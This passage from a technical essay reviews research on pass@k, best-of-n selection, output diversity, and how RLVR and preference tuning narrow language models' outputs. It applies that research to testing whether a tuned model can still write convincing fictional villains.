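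A compromise is to start with equal batches, then draw the remaining samples only for the villains who have not yet passed. Kazdan and colleagues recommend something similar, and in their simulations it helped most when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones. Because the number of samples then differs between villains, each pass rate has to be reported with its sample count.

Testing many villains also makes a false alarm more likely. If twelve villains each have a 1% pass rate and 299 samples each, there is a 46% chance that at least one never passes. One villain out of twelve with no passing samples is therefore weak evidence that the model can no longer write that character convincingly.

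### The shape of coverage curves

Brown and colleagues popularised the coverage curve, which plots coverage against the number of samples. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, and coverage often kept rising over the whole range. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, the most they drew for that set.

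They found that many of the curves roughly follow

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. With a and b both negative, coverage climbs towards 100% but more and more slowly. The fit was poor in some cases, most obviously for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs.

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that this slow climb is odd, because on any single problem the chance that no sample has passed shrinks by a constant factor with each new sample. If Maeve passes 2% of the time, that chance halves every 34 samples. The average over many problems can fall much more slowly. For example, if it falls in proportion to 1/√k, halving it requires four times as many samples.

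They attribute this to uneven difficulty. As k grows, the model solves the easier problems, and the average comes to depend on those with p close to zero. They prove that the average follows a power law only if there are enough of these very hard problems, spread in a particular way near p = 0. They checked this with the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Each problem followed the fast curve, while the average followed the slow one. A slowly rising curve for a set of villains would therefore suggest that some are far harder than others, but it would be a poor guide to how quickly any one of them would turn up.

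Kazdan and colleagues later questioned using the early part of a curve to predict the rest. They argued that the points on a curve are not independent, because they all come from the same samples, and that a power law may appear only at large k, if at all. They preferred to model how p varies between problems, using the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions. In their tests against 10,000 real samples per problem, this predicted coverage more accurately than fitting a line to the curve.

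Singh and Singh show that any such forecast still depends heavily on the chosen statistical model. Even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, 16 samples per problem for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH would be compatible with a failure rate at 1,000 samples of anything from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrows to between 3.08% and 3.19%. Adding problems can't replace drawing more samples per problem. The beta method was also far off on GSM8K, where it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% and the 10,000-sample records indicated about 0.2%. That set had one very hard problem among many easy ones, a pattern that is plausible for villains too. A test with 20 samples per villain should report pass@20 at most and not forecast pass@1,000.

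### When the judge gives a score

Some judges give a score instead of a pass or fail, and best-of-n then depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected highest of n scores is the mean plus a certain number of standard deviations. That number is

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The expression covers every case in which one draw lands at x and the other n − 1 fall below it.

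The table applies this to the mean scores that Yi and colleagues reported, 2.62 for villains and 3.21 for moral paragons. It uses a standard deviation of 0.5 between samples of the same scene, which is a guess because they did not publish one.

| Samples per character | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Villains, best of n | Paragons, best of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.62 | 3.21 |
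| 6 | 1.27 | 3.25 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.39 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.87 | 4.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.24 | 4.83 |

Drawing six samples and keeping the best is enough to lift the average villain above the average paragon, but only when the paragon gets a single attempt. If paragons are also sampled six times, they improve by the same amount and the gap of 0.59 returns. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good villain, but a claim about what tuning did to villains should use the same n for both groups.

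The result depends heavily on the guessed standard deviation. At 0.2, villains would need nearly 400 samples to reach 3.21. If the standard deviation is 0.7 for villains and 0.4 for heroes, the best villain overtakes the best hero at about 26 samples each, even though the villains' average is no better, which is a good reason to publish the spread along with the mean. The normal curve is also a rough fit for a score that starts at a fixed value and mostly loses points, so the bottom row of the table is the least reliable.

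Win rates can exaggerate a model's ability even more. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best of n samples beats a fresh sample from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time when the judge that selected it scores both. If ties are rare, the rate is close to that limit, so the best of 100 Maeves will beat an ordinary Maeve about 99% of the time whether the model writes her well or badly.

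### How far selection can reach

Best-of-n makes some outputs more likely than they were, and a quantity called the KL divergence measures the size of that change. For each output that the selection might return, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the outputs that the selection returns. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. Earlier papers had treated this as an equality. A coin toss shows why that is wrong. If a model has only two outputs, equally likely, then even perfect selection can do no more than double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The expression on the right keeps growing with n.

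The limit is about 1.0 for n = 6, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Multiplying the number of samples by ten adds at most about 2.3. If convincing Maeves make up one sample in 10,000, a procedure that always returned one would need a divergence of at least log 10,000, or 9.2, which is above the limit for even 1,000 samples. Beirami and colleagues constructed an example whose best output was exactly that rare, and selection began to find it only at around 10,000 samples.

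A simpler calculation leads to the same place. Selection can return a convincing Maeve only if the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and this is never more than n × p. At one in 10,000, a batch of 100 has a chance of about 1%. (Any particular page of dialogue is far rarer than that, but p is the combined probability of all the scenes that would pass.)

Because selection adds so little, a success is informative. If convincing Maeves were one in a million, only about one batch of 100 in every 10,000 would contain one. A single genuine pass in 100 samples puts p above roughly 0.05%, or one in 2,000, by the same 95% standard as before. A hundred failures are consistent with any pass rate up to about 3%.

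## Comparing the tuned model with its base model: results from mathematics and code

Measuring the effect of tuning requires the base model's pass rate as well as the tuned model's. If a chat model writes a convincing villain in 1% of samples, the rate before tuning could have been 10% or 0.1%. A researcher therefore draws the same number of samples from both models, judges them by the same standard, and plots each model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes.

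In mathematics and code, the two curves often cross. The tuned model leads at k = 1, and the base model overtakes it at some larger k. An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Chance per sample, problem A | Chance per sample, problem B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Tuned | 50% | 0.05% | 25% | 50% | 52% |

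The tuned model is five times as likely as the base model to succeed on its first try, but the base model overtakes it at 14 samples because training has left the tuned model almost unable to solve problem B.

### How reward on sampled answers narrows a model

Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of RLVR, or a close variant. For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes the answer's advantage:

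A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. This happens often with hard problems. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will fail all eight 92% of the time, compared with 17% for a problem it solves in 20% of attempts. Training therefore mostly reinforces what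 the model already does fairly often.

The same thing happens to different solutions of one problem. Suppose a model writes one correct solution in 20% of samples and another in 1%. The common solution appears in 83% of groups of eight samples and the rare one in 8%. Training therefore usually strengthens only the common solution, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the rare solution tends to become less likely even though it is correct.

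Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) call this distribution sharpening in *Flat-RLVR*. They define it as growth in log(P(common) / P(rare)), where "common" and "rare" are both correct answers. They propose a change to the training that slows this growth. In their experiments, a model trained with the change kept more probability on rare correct answers than one trained with standard GRPO.

The model can also get better or worse at a problem without earning any reward on it. It uses the same weights for every problem, so an update from one problem changes its answers to others.

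### The crossing that Yue and colleagues reported

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on six sets of mathematics problems, from school level to AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The base models were mainly from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompts contained no worked examples, and k went up to 128 or 1,024, depending on the problem set. The tuned models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its tuned version at k = 128.

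The results for code and visual reasoning were similar, but the starting models in those tests had already gone through instruction tuning or similar training. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of RLVR rather than measuring the effect of all the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME24 problems each 7-billion-parameter model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the tuned model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the tuned model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

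To follow the change during training, they ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
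| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, first-try success rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on new ones. Over the same period, pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points. The later training therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it had practised, while reducing its coverage of new ones.

The losses were much smaller early on. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the tuned models scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on the new problems. On MATH500, an easier set, all six scored higher, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These figures fit poorly with the paper's general claim that base models consistently score higher at large k.

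They also changed parts of the set-up to see whether the narrowing would go away:

- **More answers per training problem.** Raising the group size from 8 to 32 gives rare successes more chances to appear. It improved pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the tuned one. This run had only 220 steps because of its cost.
- **A KL penalty.** This penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point, so one might expect it to preserve coverage. With a small penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), pass@1 was about the same and pass@128 was much lower.
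- **A higher temperature.** They raised the tuned model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the tuned model remained behind.

The temperature check matters because the main experiments used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 95%, both of which suppress unlikely tokens. If a tuned model gives its most likely token a probability of 96%, nucleus sampling at 95% removes every alternative, while a less certain base model keeps several. The sampling settings could therefore account for some of the problems the tuned model no longer solves, though probably not all of them.

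### How firm the evidence for a crossing is

The pass@k curves of two models can cross by chance. The points on each curve come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't show that one model leads at small k and trails at large k. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) therefore computes a confidence band for the whole difference between the curves, and counts a crossing only if the tuned model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

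By that standard, only one of nine public RLVR models showed a crossing under the usual length limits, and it did so narrowly. None did after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence.

Length limits strongly affected the results. Base models often write longer answers, and a program marks an answer wrong if the limit cuts it off. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one starting model's answers and 12.2% of those from its tuned version, DeepScaleR-1.5B. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a well-supported one at 32,000.

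Yang then tested four tuned models on 1,060 other competition problems with the longest limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model at between roughly 10 and 60 samples. The two with 7 billion showed no clear loss within 128 samples. Narrowing therefore occurs in some models, but RLVR doesn't automatically cause it.

The losses were also very uneven. One starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Across the test, most of the hardest problems became easier, but the success rate collapsed on about 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On those, the tuned model usually finished its answer normally but repeatedly gave the same wrong result.

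### Counting what training gains and loses

Pass@k can hide changes that cancel out, because a model that stops solving ten problems and starts solving ten others has the same coverage as before. Kim and colleagues counted these losses and gains separately for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 256 samples per problem on five sets of mathematics problems. After standard GRPO, both the base and tuned models solved 57.7% of the problems, only the base model solved 6.3%, only the tuned model solved 5.4%, and neither solved 30.6%.

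The 6.3% is a share of all problems, since the four figures add up to 100%, although the paper describes it as a share of the problems the base model could solve. The tuned model therefore lost about a tenth of the problems the base model could solve. The net loss is less than one percentage point. Three of the five sets have only 30 problems each, so if the sets count equally, one or two AIME problems could reverse it. The numbers of problems gained and lost are better evidence than the net figure.

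With the changed training, the model lost only 2.8% and gained 6.3%. Kim and colleagues call their method Flat-RLVR because it steers training toward weights where small changes do little harm. At intervals during training, it nudges the weights in the direction that does the most harm, computes the update there, and applies that update to the original weights. In a coding test, pass@256 was 91.5% for the starting model, 85.6% after standard GRPO and 89.6% with Flat-RLVR, so the new method recovered most but not all of the loss.

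In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted in the same way but drew far more samples, from 1,024 to 16,384 per question in the main comparisons. They mainly studied ProRL, a training method that Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) had presented as evidence that long reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. Four of ProRL's developers also worked on this study.

ProRL starts from a small model that has already learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model. To keep the model exploring during a long training run, it modifies GRPO to let rare tokens gain probability faster, skip groups with no useful signal, and periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with a newer version of the model being trained.

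Of 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, logic, factual knowledge and code, both models solved 2,400 and neither solved 805. The first version of ProRL solved 36 that the starting model missed, and missed 163 that the starting model solved. It may have missed some of those 163 through bad luck, since a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts will often miss it. But if training had changed nothing, luck would have produced roughly as many gains as losses.

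The results for individual tasks support both sides of this debate. On a graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions on the first try, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 samples. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% on the first try but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024 samples. On three other tasks, it stayed ahead at every sample count that Wu and colleagues tested, which supports the original claim for those tasks.

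### Training that extends a model's reach

Cai and colleagues report the clearest gains beyond the starting model. Their method, a form of curriculum learning, addresses groups of answers that give no training signal because they all failed. They first sample each problem up to 256 times to find out how hard it is for the model. They then choose ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten that it fails to solve within 256 attempts, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20. This gives GRPO some successes to reinforce. They repeat the cycle three times.

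Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The five starting models had left a total of 538 problems unsolved, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The published totals also imply that the trained models failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

Part of the gain may come from learning to present an answer properly. Cai and colleagues report a first-try score of 17.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same model. A low starting score leaves more room for improvements that have little to do with reasoning. Better presentation does not explain the gains at 256 samples as easily.

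The important difference from standard RLVR is that the model learns from solutions it didn't write. Other comparisons point in the same direction:

- Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning stayed above its base model at every k.
- Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same data in two ways. With SFT, coverage at 256 samples held steady or rose on all six benchmarks. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell on four.
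- Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT and with four versions of GRPO, then drew up to 4,096 samples for each of 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and stayed behind. The SFT version remained ahead throughout.

Reinforcement learning alone can sometimes extend what a model can do, provided it starts from at least a few successes. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (going back to 0 after 9). Three small models learned each operation separately and performed it almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out problems that combined them, even with 64 samples per problem.

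GRPO made no difference to two of the models, but it raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, from 0% to 48% accuracy with one sample. According to the training logs, this was because Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, so GRPO had a few correct answers to reinforce. When the models were given some worked combinations before GRPO, all three improved, often with 64 samples as well as with one.

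Gemma's result is a good reason for caution about pass@k. Qu treats pass@k as only a proxy for what a model can produce, because the score depends on the problems, the sampling settings and the number of samples. A score of zero on 150 problems would have wrongly suggested that Gemma could produce nothing that reinforcement learning could use.

### Could the base model be guessing?

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, as in the test from the previous section with only 30 possible answers. Suppose such a test has 100 problems. An untrained model that guesses at random has a 3.3% chance of being right on each sample and reaches a pass@100 of 97%. A trained model that solves 60 of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest reaches only 60%, so the guesser appears far more capable.

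Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ, gives the opposite result. At τ = 0.2, the guesser scores zero and the trained model scores 60%. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with a weight of

k × (1 − τ)^(k − 1).

At k = 100, about 95% of that weight falls on thresholds below 3%, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on whether a model succeeds at least occasionally.

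On five mathematical tasks, with test problems that differed from the training problems, the base model scored 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. After GRPO, it scored 22.7% and 12.0%. On a probability task where the base model had beaten the tuned model at large k, its advantage appeared only at very low thresholds and had shrunk sharply by τ = 0.025.

Guessing probably explains some crossings but can't explain all. The crossing also appeared in code, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems their models had solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the tuned model's 25.

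A high threshold can also hide rare successes that matter to a patient user. A writer willing to read 100 drafts can use a model that succeeds once in 50, but that model scores zero at τ = 0.2. Low thresholds are more relevant for testing whether an ability survives, as long as someone checks that the successes are genuine.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People often summarise this research by saying that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding what it could already do. This combines two claims, that training adds little new ability and that it takes none away, and the evidence for each is very different.

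The first claim has reasonable support for standard RLVR. Tuned models solve few problems that their starting models never solve, and Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the tuned model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. The gains with worked solutions, and some of ProRL's results, show that the claim doesn't extend to every kind of training.

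The second claim doesn't follow, and a crossing of the two curves is evidence against it. If the tuned curve lies below the base curve at large k, the tuned model solves fewer problems than the base model in k samples. It may still be able to solve the problems it missed at a much lower rate, but the curve is not evidence that it can.

On Yang's problem that went from 14 successes in 128 attempts to none, the base model's success rate was roughly 11%. The tuned model's is below about 2.3% by the 95% standard from the previous section, and could be 1% or one in a billion. For problems that had collapsed like this, Yang also gave tuned models the opening of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long. Most remained unsolved, so an unlucky first step doesn't fully explain the failures.

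Wu and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable each model found correct solutions written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. On AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12. Because perplexity is an average per token, this rise makes a given 100-token passage nearly four billion times less likely. The chance of solving the question may fall far less, because other wordings of the same solution also count.

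### What carries over to villains

The method of comparison carries over well. Each villain needs results from both models under the same conditions, and there are four possible outcomes:

| Convincing samples from the base model | Convincing samples from the tuned model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The tuned model can still write this villain, and the pass rates show how much rarer or more common good versions became |
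| Yes | No | The villain is out of the tuned model's reach for this number of samples |
| No | Yes | The tuned model has the ability, and tuning may have helped |
| No | No | The test gives no evidence about what tuning did |

Yang's results also suggest that the length limit should not cut off one model's scenes more often than the other's, and that researchers should record how often it cuts off each model's. The uneven losses are another reason to report results for each villain separately.

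The base model may not follow an instruction to act as Maeve. Yue and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same prompt and found that base models sometimes wrote nonsense but still solved hard problems with enough samples. For fiction, it would make sense to run a second comparison in which the base model continues the opening of a story. If it fails with the instruction but succeeds with the story, the failure came from difficulty following instructions.

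There is no program to check fiction, so the test relies on a judge. If that judge mistakenly passes 1% of bad scenes, a model that never writes a convincing villain would still have a pass@100 of 63%. Someone therefore has to reread the scenes that pass, much as Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers.

RLVR and preference tuning differ most in what they reward. In RLVR, a correct answer never gets a negative advantage, so rare correct solutions lose probability mainly because training rarely reinforces them. Preference tuning rewards whatever the judges like. If they prefer kindness and honesty, a skilfully deceitful Maeve could score below average, and training would make her less likely every time she appeared. Preference tuning could therefore harm villains more than RLVR harms rare solutions in mathematics. If the judges reward good fiction, it could do less harm,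 or even help.

Losing some possible outputs to tuning may matter less for villains than for mathematics, because a mathematics problem usually has a single correct answer, while many different scenes could make Maeve convincing. This advantage disappears if tuning suppresses deceit in general. Direct measurements of how tuning narrows creative writing are more informative on this point than results from mathematics.

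The curves for villains may not cross. In mathematics the tuned model starts ahead, but Jun and colleagues found lower average scores after preference tuning in their experiment with mostly immoral casts, so for villains the tuned model could be behind from the first sample. Whether it then catches up depends on how often it writes a convincing villain. If the base model writes a convincing Maeve in 10% of samples and the tuned model in 1%, the tuned model will have nearly caught up by 300 samples. If the tuned model's rate is one in a million, its curve will stay almost flat at any number of samples a person could read.

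## Drawing samples that differ from one another

A hundred samples of Maeve's scene may contain only a handful of different villains. If the tuned model usually writes the scene as a quarrel, most samples will be the same quarrel with different insults.

Suppose the scene allows 21 plots, and Maeve is convincing only in the one where she arrives disguised as a fugitive. A narrow model writes the quarrel 90% of the time and each of the other 20 plots 0.5% of the time, while a varied model writes all 21 equally often. In 100 samples, the narrow model produces about nine different plots on average and the varied model produces nearly all 21. The chance of getting the disguise at least once is 39% for the narrow model and 99% for the varied one. The narrow model needs 100 samples to have about the same chance of producing the disguise as the varied model has in 10.

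Counting distinct villains helps explain a low pass rate. Sampling with more variety may help if the model keeps repeating one bad idea, but is unlikely to if it already tries many ideas and writes them all badly.

### How repetitive tuned models are

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two popular chat models tuned from it, Llama-Instruct and Tulu 3, for four-line poems on everyday topics. For four of the topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), they took five random poems from each model and had people compare them in pairs. They ran separate contests for which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which people preferred.

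The base model wrote the winning poem in all four originality contests, in none of the pleasantness contests and in one of the four preference contests. Its typical poem ranked low on preference, with a median of 10.5 out of 15. West and Potts chose a contest because people usually judge art by its best examples, which is also the reason to draw many villains and select the best.

The published poems also show how repetitive tuning can make a model. Of one tuned model's five poems about coffee, three open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its poems about sleep begin with "Softly".

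This test was small, with only 60 comparisons per contest, so each poem appeared in about eight. An original four-line poem is also much easier to write than a page of consistent scheming. But the test is direct evidence that tuning can remove some of a model's most original writing.

*Artificial Hivemind*, a much larger study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), also found repetition. For their Infinity-Chat dataset, they collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. They gave 100 of the questions to more than 70 models and drew 50 answers per question from each model. They measured how similar the answers were with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity score near 0 means two texts are unrelated, and 1 means their embeddings match.

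Jiang and colleagues found that in 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82, and two versions of Qwen once returned the same motto word for word. Switching to another chat model may therefore add less variety than a writer would hope. The researchers didn't investigate the cause, so their results don't show how much of the repetition comes from tuning.

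### How to count distinct villains

Embedding similarity is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the models in the Infinity-Chat study. Even pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

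Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same format. This doesn't explain all of it, since ordinary pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often. Nobody has measured how similar human answers to these prompts would be.

This matters for villains because every sample has the same queen, king and tower. A sample in which Maeve blackmails Erawan and one in which she seduces him could easily have a similarity score above 0.7. For the same reason, the high similarity that Berlaimont and colleagues found among their game plots doesn't show that the plots had the same ideas.

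Clustering algorithms sort the embeddings into groups, but the number of groups depends heavily on the algorithm. For metaphors on 12 topics, one method produced between 22 and 41 groups per topic and another produced between 6 and 17. For the original answers about time, three methods produced 42, 5 and 4 groups.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 750 new answers about time and label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest of the pool contained many rarer comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Some of that variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that used only one, 85.1% compared time to a river. The answers came from 15 models, and the researchers didn't check whether each model produced rare comparisons of its own.

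For Maeve, the label should record what she wants from Erawan and how she tries to get it. If she offers a false alliance to get the key in two scenes, they count as one villain, even if one takes place at a feast and the other at a gate. A person can label a few hundred scenes while reading them, and a language model can label more if a person checks some of the labels.

The labels also give an effective number of villains:

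effective number = exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ log sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of samples with label i. Ten equally common villains give 10. The narrow model from the invented example has an effective number of only 1.9, although 100 of its samples contain about nine plots. Because the test is looking for rare villains, the full list of labels and counts is more useful than this summary.

Labels that occur only once are also useful for deciding when to stop sampling. If 5 of 100 scenes have a label that no other scene shares, the next scene has roughly a 5% chance of getting a new label. This is the Good–Turing estimate.

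### Ways to widen the draw

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to get more varied stories from one model. It measures diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different items would be as varied as the whole set. It averages this score over eight features, including premise, setting and main character. A language model graded each story's quality from 0 to 20, and only stories that scored at least 95% of the story-writing model's usual quality on that prompt counted towards diversity.

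| Method | Claude Opus 4.8: diversity | Claude Opus 4.8: mean quality | GPT-OSS-120B: diversity | GPT-OSS-120B: mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5.53 | 15.2 | 6.26 | 12.8 |
| Temperature 1.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 6.32 | 11.5 |
| A list of stories in one answer | 5.65 | 11.8 | 3.90 | 6.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 6.91 | 14.1 | 6.43 | 10.6 |
| Random personas | 8.37 | 15.7 | 8.95 | 12.1 |
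| Gacha Decoding | 11.84 | 17.3 | 12.84 | 13.4 |

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make samples differ, but it helps little because it also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-OSS-120B wrote slightly more varied stories, but their quality fell enough to cancel almost all the gain. At 3, diversity among acceptable stories fell well below the ordinary level, even when the model could choose only from its ten most likely tokens.

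A higher temperature doesn't turn a tuned model back into its base model. When West and Potts asked models for a random number from 0 to 10, tuned models strongly favoured 7. They raised the temperature until the smaller tuned models were at least as uncertain as their base model. The tuned models' choices were still less even than the base model's, because much of the added randomness went to invalid answers.

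A researcher could instead vary the premise in the prompt, setting Maeve's approach at a feast in one batch and during a siege in another, or ask the model to write as a randomly chosen kind of author. In the table, random personas raised diversity by about half with little change in quality. Rewording the prompt alone may do less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their metaphor prompts, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Embedding diversity rose, and under the strongest wordings the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the study didn't measure quality.

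Requesting several candidates in one response helps the model avoid repeating earlier ones. Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, also has the model give a probability for each candidate. In the comparison by Geng and colleagues, it raised the diversity of Claude Opus 4.8's stories by a quarter, but only 47% of the stories met the quality threshold, compared with 80% under ordinary sampling. With plain lists, only 19% did. Both methods may suit one-line villain concepts better than full scenes. For pass@k, each response counts as one draw, however many candidates it contains.

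Gacha Decoding takes its name from vending machines that dispense random toys, and it leaves the random choices to a program. For a story, the process works as follows:

1. The model names up to four decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting or the narrator.
2. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one.
3. It lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, and the generator picks again. This continues until every decision has an answer.
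4. The model proposes eight overall approaches, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story.

Four decisions allow more than eight million combinations, although many would lead to similar stories. The dice are essential because, in a test with 128 stories per prompt, diversity fell from 10.08 to 6.75 when Claude Opus 4.8 made the "random" choices itself.

Gacha Decoding had the highest diversity in the table and, for both models, higher quality than ordinary sampling. But with another model, Inkling Large, average quality fell from 17.0 to 16.0, and only 52% of stories met the threshold, compared with 89% under ordinary sampling. The comparison also somewhat favours the prompting methods, because their prompts named the features used to measure diversity. Each story needs about seven calls to the model. The quality grades were for stories in general, so they could fail to reflect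 flaws specific to villains, such as a villain explaining an original plan to everyone.

Exploration during decoding changes the draw without changing the prompt. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, propose a method called ESamp, which trains a small network while the model writes a batch of texts in parallel. From the model's first layer, the network tries to predict what its last layer will compute. It predicts well when the text resembles what the batch has already produced, and badly when the text goes somewhere new. ESamp compares the probability P that the model gives a token with the probability Q that the network's prediction implies:

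new probability ∝ P × (P / Q)^β

Suppose the model gives "snarls" a probability of 60% and "smiles" 40%, while the network predicts 80% and 20% because the other scenes are full of snarling. With β at its default of 0.25, the probability of "smiles" rises to about 46%.

ESamp slows generation by less than 5%, but its measured gain in story diversity is small. For 16 continuations per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Vendi score rose from 1.62 to 1.67. The continuations also became more predictable to another language model, which Zeng and colleagues count as better quality. Predictable prose can still be dull, so this measure is weak evidence about villains. The method also needs access to the model's internal computations, which rules out most commercial chat models. Because the scenes in a batch influence one another, they are not independent draws.

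### What a changed prompt measures

Suppose the plain prompt for Maeve's scene yields 1 pass in 300 samples and a Gacha-style procedure yields 40. The model can write a convincing Maeve when something guides it towards a good plan. But the 40 passes are almost useless for estimating how often it does so by default, because the dice selected unusual plans far more often than the model would have.

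How much credit the model deserves for a pass depends on where the guidance came from. If the prompt tells Maeve to pose as a fugitive and ask for shelter, the prompt's writer has supplied the strategy, and a pass shows only that the model can carry it out. With Gacha Decoding, the model invents the options itself, so a pass is evidence that it can both devise a strategy and carry it out. Random personas fall in between, because a persona may hint at a plan without stating one.

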